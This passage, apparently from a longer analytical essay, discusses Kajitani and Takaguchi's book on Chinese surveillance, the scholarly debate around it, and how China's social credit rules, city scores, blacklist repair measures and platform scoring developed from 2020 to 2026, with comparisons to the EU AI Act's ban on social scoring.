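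Kajitani had described this kind of danger in general terms seven months earlier, in an essay for the literary magazine Gunzo. The economist Narita Yusuke had argued that democracies had suffered more deaths and economic damage from Covid-19. Two political scientists had replied that the link with deaths disappeared once they allowed for how open each country was with its data. Kajitani thought both sides had failed to separate natural risks from those that human institutions create. He wrote that democracy might not be the best defence against a new virus, but almost nobody would dispute that it helps reduce man-made risks such as the abuse of state power.

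In Zhengzhou, the state's own epidemic controls became such a risk. Publicity and party discipline partly corrected this, but the inspectors belonged to the same party as the people they punished, and the red codes soon came back.

### Suzuki's charge and Kajitani's reply

By then Suzuki Ken of Meiji University had already raised a serious objection to the book in a review in the 2020 volume of the journal *Gendai Chugoku* ("Modern China"). That autumn he also wrote about the long and often hostile relations between mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong for the newsletter of the Japan Association for Modern China Studies (2020). The account of his review given here relies solely on the reply by Kajitani, whose book he had criticized.

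According to that account, Suzuki gave the authors some credit for arguing that civic publicness must control surveillance technology, and for what they wrote about the inhumanity of the internment camps in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale. But he concluded that the book endorses a dictatorship's pursuit of total surveillance.

Kajitani answered with a distinction from Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. Sen uses the term transcendental institutionalism for an approach, which he associates with Kant and John Rawls, that first works out what perfectly just institutions would look like and then measures societies against them. Sen prefers to compare actual conditions and ask whether people are removing particular injustices, even in a society far from the ideal. Kajitani placed Suzuki among those who begin from the ideal. He wrote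 that the criticism made sense only if Suzuki's priority was to refuse recognition to any system that fell short of it.

The word "recognition" comes from Hegel, by way of the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath and the philosopher Ivan Boldyrev. In their theory, rewards and punishments only partly explain why people follow rules. People must also accept those incentives as part of an institution they recognise, and they can withdraw that acceptance and seek change. Kajitani infers that China's Covid controls depended partly on what people there recognised as legitimate, and that a dictatorship did not simply force them on the population. As evidence, he notes that hardly anyone in Japan or the West wanted to copy the controls, however effective they were. He concludes that societies with different values must recognise each other before they can develop norms that hold for all of them. For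 him, criticism of Chinese injustice is therefore compatible with dialogue about shared problems, and depends on it.

This answers the charge if Suzuki meant that the authors approve of the system. Explaining why people accept something is not the same as recommending it, and Kajitani had said plainly in 2020 that he could not endorse the Chinese model. Even the passages Suzuki praised are hard to reconcile with an endorsement. But a book can help a government without its authors intending it. Officials would be glad to hear a foreign scholar say that the people they watch are happy, and Kajitani does not address this possibility. He attributes Suzuki's objection to a philosophical assumption that Suzuki may not have held.

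Kajitani also leaves out part of what Sen's method requires. We can judge whether injustice is shrinking only if people are free to report it, and his own article describes the detention of people who tried. Public acceptance of the Covid controls is also weak evidence of recognition, because people who objected loudly enough risked arrest. He also moves too easily from recognising Chinese people as partners in a discussion to recognising the state that governs them, when a critic can do the first without the second.

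Xinjiang is the hardest case for the word "happy", because people in the camps have not exchanged data for convenience. The camps do not refute the thesis, because a government that counts only total benefit can please a large majority while locking up a minority, and can use much the same technology for both. Tabata's survey includes the journalist Geoffrey Cain's 2021 book on how the Chinese state watches Uyghurs with cameras, facial recognition and AI, and how technology companies comply for business reasons. Kajitani could have made Xinjiang his main argument against utilitarian government, and it would have been a better answer to Suzuki than Sen or Hegel. In his reply, he mentions the camps only once, when listing what Suzuki had liked about the book.

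## How the distinction has held up against Chinese policy, 2020 to 2026

On 7 December 2020, sixteen months after Kajitani and Takaguchi published their book, the General Office of China's State Council told ministries and local governments to prevent "improper application and even abuse" of the social credit system's blacklists and punishments, in DigiChina's translation, *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020). The government released the circular on 18 December, according to gov.cn's *China boosts efforts to deter bad faith* (2020).

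### Limits on recording and punishing

Under the circular, officials can record an act as untrustworthy only if a legally valid document, such as a court judgment or a notice of a fine, establishes it. A national catalogue and its local supplements determine what may go into a public credit record. Before blacklisting anyone, an agency must explain its reasons and answer any objection. The State Council reserved blacklists for grave misconduct: endangering people's health or lives, damaging fair competition or social order, defying legal duties in ways that discredit courts and agencies, or refusing national defence duties. It gave ministries until the end of 2021 to make their lists comply. It also asked officials to be lenient with minors and with people who default because of a disaster or an epidemic.

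The circular also forbids any department to force banks, credit firms or trade associations to punish people on its list. This makes a company's part in joint punishment voluntary, at least on paper. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, followed the same principle in a draft list of fourteen punishments, *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）（征求意见稿）* (2021) ("National Basic List of Punishments for Breaches of Trust"). Under the draft, state bodies may restrict an offender's spending, schooling or travel abroad, and may withhold subsidies and prizes. Private organisations may decide for themselves to lend more cautiously or to mention the offence in a commercial credit report. Officials had drawn much the same line between state and company as Kajitani and Takaguchi, although they put both kinds of punishment on one list.

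The 2020 limits had a large gap. A punishment needed a basis in law or regulation, but a policy document from the Communist Party's leadership or the State Council was also enough, so either body could authorise new punishments without passing a law. In March 2025 the party and the State Council narrowed this gap in guidelines titled *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). A measure that takes away rights or adds duties now requires a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation.

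The same guidelines extend the blacklists to more fields. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025) reports 23 measures, one of which calls for new lists covering the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. People and firms on the lists for serious offenders can lose access to government funds, tax breaks, public tenders and civil service jobs. The leadership has therefore made blacklisting more rule-bound without using it less, and it has also told the courts to follow strict procedures when they declare someone a defaulter.

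### The missing national law

The 2014 plan had promised a basic body of credit law by 2020. China's legislature put research on a social credit law into its plan in 2018, and officials had an internal draft two years later, according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* On 14 November 2022, the planning agency published a draft compiled with the central bank and other bodies (Table.Media, 2022). China Briefing's *Building China's Social Credit System* describes the draft's four fields as government, companies, society and the courts, nearly the same as in the 2014 plan.

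The draft law did not combine the schemes. If it had, it might have been the strongest evidence against the book. 9DASHLINE found that the drafters had put unification ahead of clarity, and that the system remained a patchwork in which local governments followed their own priorities. Table.Media expected the law to affect mainly companies, and noted that existing rules already covered every area in the draft.

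Progress on the bill then slowed. In its five-year legislative plan of September 2023, the legislature's standing committee placed it twelfth among 51 second-rank projects, which it would take up once conditions were ripe (translated in NPC Observer 2023). The government's action plan for 2024 and 2025, *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, called for faster work on the law, and the March 2025 guidelines repeated the call. In January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted. The standing committee's legislative plan for 2026, as revised in April, names 15 bills under review, 19 for a first reading and others in preparation, but not the social credit law. The committee can add a bill at any time, but it evidently does not consider this one urgent.

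Local legislatures have also passed their own rules. Chaoyang, a city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, adopted social credit regulations in June 2026, and the province approved them in July. They define public credit information as the records that agencies and courts produce in their work, and market credit information as the records of credit firms, trade associations and chambers of commerce. Together the two make up "social credit information", which the city wants shared under the party's leadership. The regulations distinguish the two kinds of information, but grouping them under one term helps explain why outsiders keep missing the difference.

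### City scores as rewards

City scores survived these reforms in a weaker form. In 2019 the planning agency had already said that cities could use personal credit points to reward people but not to punish them, according to a China News report listed in the bibliography of Knight's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025). The March 2025 guidelines made this national policy. Local governments and departments with the means may evaluate individuals and use the results as a reference when rewarding people. The evaluations may not use private information or information unrelated to credit.

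The guidelines thus make scoring optional for the city, but they do not give residents a right to refuse, and Weihai had enrolled every adult automatically. Rewards can also hurt people who don't receive them. If high scorers do not have to pay a hospital deposit, everyone else still has to find the money, although no official has punished them. This matters little with benefits as small as Weihai's, but the rule against punishment would not stop a city from offering larger ones.

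Some of these schemes have lasted a long time without attracting much notice. Knight cites an April 2010 China News report that most people in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, did not know about its new credit scheme, and that opinions of it were mixed. The score office in Suzhou was nearly empty nine years after that report. Knight also cites a report from November 2022, when the province approved Suining as a pilot area for credit management.

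Cities also have reasons to collect data that have little to do with scoring residents. The central government monitors the "credit" of each city as a whole. In a plan for 2025 to 2027, Xiamen's municipal government (2025) ordered a monthly analysis of the city's results and said it wanted to stay ahead nationally. It also ordered the full collection of records on social insurance, water, electricity, gas, tax, property and housing funds. Officials in Xiamen can benefit from complete records even if nobody ever uses them to score residents. Kajitani and Takaguchi's category of city scoring pilots does not cover this monitoring, in which the central government grades the city.

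### Getting off a list

Until recently, each ministry had its own way of removing people from its blacklist. In November 2025 the planning agency issued common rules, the *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, which took effect on 1 April 2026. The rules sort offences into minor, ordinary and serious. Agencies normally do not publish minor offences, but they publish ordinary ones for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years.

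If a regulator suspends a building firm's licence, for example, the offence counts as serious. After a year the firm can apply through the government website Credit China to have the record withdrawn. Any fixed-term suspension must have ended, and the firm must have corrected the fault, met all its obligations and made a public promise about its honesty. The regulator that imposed the penalty decides, usually within seven working days of accepting the application, and nobody may charge a fee. If the regulator agrees, agencies stop publishing and sharing the record and lift the punishments that went with it. If a firm lies in its application, the website shows this for three years, and the firm cannot apply again during that time.

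The rules go further for individuals, since Credit China will in principle no longer publish their offences. In 2018 it showed defaulters' names, ages and identity numbers. But the rules do not mention the courts' defaulter blacklist, and the courts have their own website, so defaulters will probably still be named publicly. They still have to comply with the judgment to get off the list.

In a December 2025 notice to banks, the central bank used the term "credit repair" for a different measure, which applied to the register that lenders consult before making a loan. The central bank would hide overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The central bank presented this as help for people still suffering from the after-effects of Covid-19. A borrower with both a late loan and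 an unpaid court judgment could have the loan hidden in the banks' register and still be unable to buy a plane ticket because of the judgment.

### Ant and the other platforms

Chinese regulators also separated Ant's score more clearly from bank lending. In April 2021 they required Ant to apply for a licence for personal credit reporting, and central bank rules in force since January 2022 bar financial institutions from buying such services from unlicensed companies. A score that lets a hotel guest skip the deposit is therefore legally different from a file that a bank uses to decide on a loan. This separation fits the book's account of Sesame Credit as a commercial product and removes some of the semi-official standing that misled reporters in 2015.

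The limits on public records do not apply to companies like Ant. The planning agency's explanation of the 2025 catalogue, *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明*, lists 13 categories of information, including court judgments, professional titles and awards for honesty. Public bodies may add other information to a credit record only if another law or central policy allows it. The agency also says that the catalogue does not restrict what other organisations lawfully collect. According to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026), the planning agency and other departments again issued a catalogue and a punishment list in April 2026, still with 13 categories in the catalogue and 14 measures in the list.

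The two sides may not stay separate, however. The March 2025 guidelines call for public and market credit information to "merge" (融合), and make sharing the norm among state bodies. They encourage platform companies to use their big data to reward trustworthy people, and toexchange more of their business information with public credit records. They also call for platforms to restrict dishonest traders jointly. Under this kind of joint punishment, carried out mostly by companies, a seller whom one shopping site has caught cheating could lose privileges on several others, with state records as part of the evidence.

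So far the firmest plans concern businesses. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office announced a framework to combine public evaluations of companies with market assessments so that small firms can borrow more easily, as Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported. The guidelines also call for credit supervision of some individuals, namely livestream hosts and people who run their own media accounts. Judging their honesty in trade could easily turn into judging what they say.

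The social scoring ban in the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers companies and other private scorers as well as public authorities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The final law prohibits using AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A landlord who turned away tenants because of an AI score based on their friendships could break this law, just as a city could. Oya had relied on the customer's freedom to leave, which is not part of the European test.

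### Fragmentation in the research

Recent scholars have found divisions within the state as well as between state and company. Vincent Brussee's 2023 book on social credit is subtitled "The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire". Knight's thesis compares "technopolitical visions and realities", and its sources include party documents from 1993 onwards and yearly monitoring reports on the credit of Chinese cities.

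Szwajnoch's *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (2025), a dissertation at the University of Silesia in Poland, is the most direct test of the system's power over individuals. Szwajnoch selected more than 400 Chinese documents from thousands to study whether social credit helps Beijing control and censor people, and concluded that it largely does not. The system mostly uses data that agencies would collect anyway in their ordinary work, and most of its working punishments reuse older ones. Parts that could punish people more harshly for breaking censorship rules either do not operate or may not belong to the system. Szwajnoch attributes the failure of a blacklist for online conduct to a lack of interest in carrying it out.

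Szwajnoch also examined scores for individuals and households, including a "personal ecology score" and points for teachers in the city of Lishui. The dissertation presents these schemes as attempts to solve particular problems, and finds that officials at every level tend to put their own office's purposes ahead of building a coherent national system. Central ministries pursue different aims even before local governments interpret their orders. Kajitani and Takaguchi's division into three kinds of scheme is too tidy, because "city scores" alone include projects with little in common.

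These findings support the book's correction of foreign reports more than its theory of rule by algorithm, because most of the punishments in use are ones that courts and ministries already had.

Szwajnoch relied on official documents because Covid-19, the sensitivity of the subject and political tension ruled out research in China. Such documents are a poor guide to what officials do informally. For example, a reader could not have learned from any published rule that five people in Zhengzhou could turn depositors' codes red. The conclusion about the internet blacklist may also become outdated, since the March 2025 guidelines again call for one in that field.

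### The single score in 2026

The old story still circulates. On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 told its audience that the Communist Party had introduced a system that rates every citizen around the clock. According to the channel, street cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour all feed one giant database. It said that people lose points for crossing at a red light, playing video games for too long, owing money or writing a careless comment, and that those with low ratings automatically lose the right to buy plane and fast-train tickets.

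The channel combined features of separate schemes, such as the courts' travel bans and city points for giving blood, much as Mitchell and Diamond had in 2018. It did not use their qualifiers, "could" and "possible", even though national guidelines had by then limited personal scores to rewards.

A more careful concern is that technology could make such a combination easier. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported in November on a study by a Chinese legal scholar, who argued that adding AI to the system could greatly increase the government's ability to monitor and assess citizens, and risk creating large-scale surveillance. An AI system that could match records across ministries would remove one of the practical obstacles that Szwajnoch describes, though it would not make the ministries want to cooperate.
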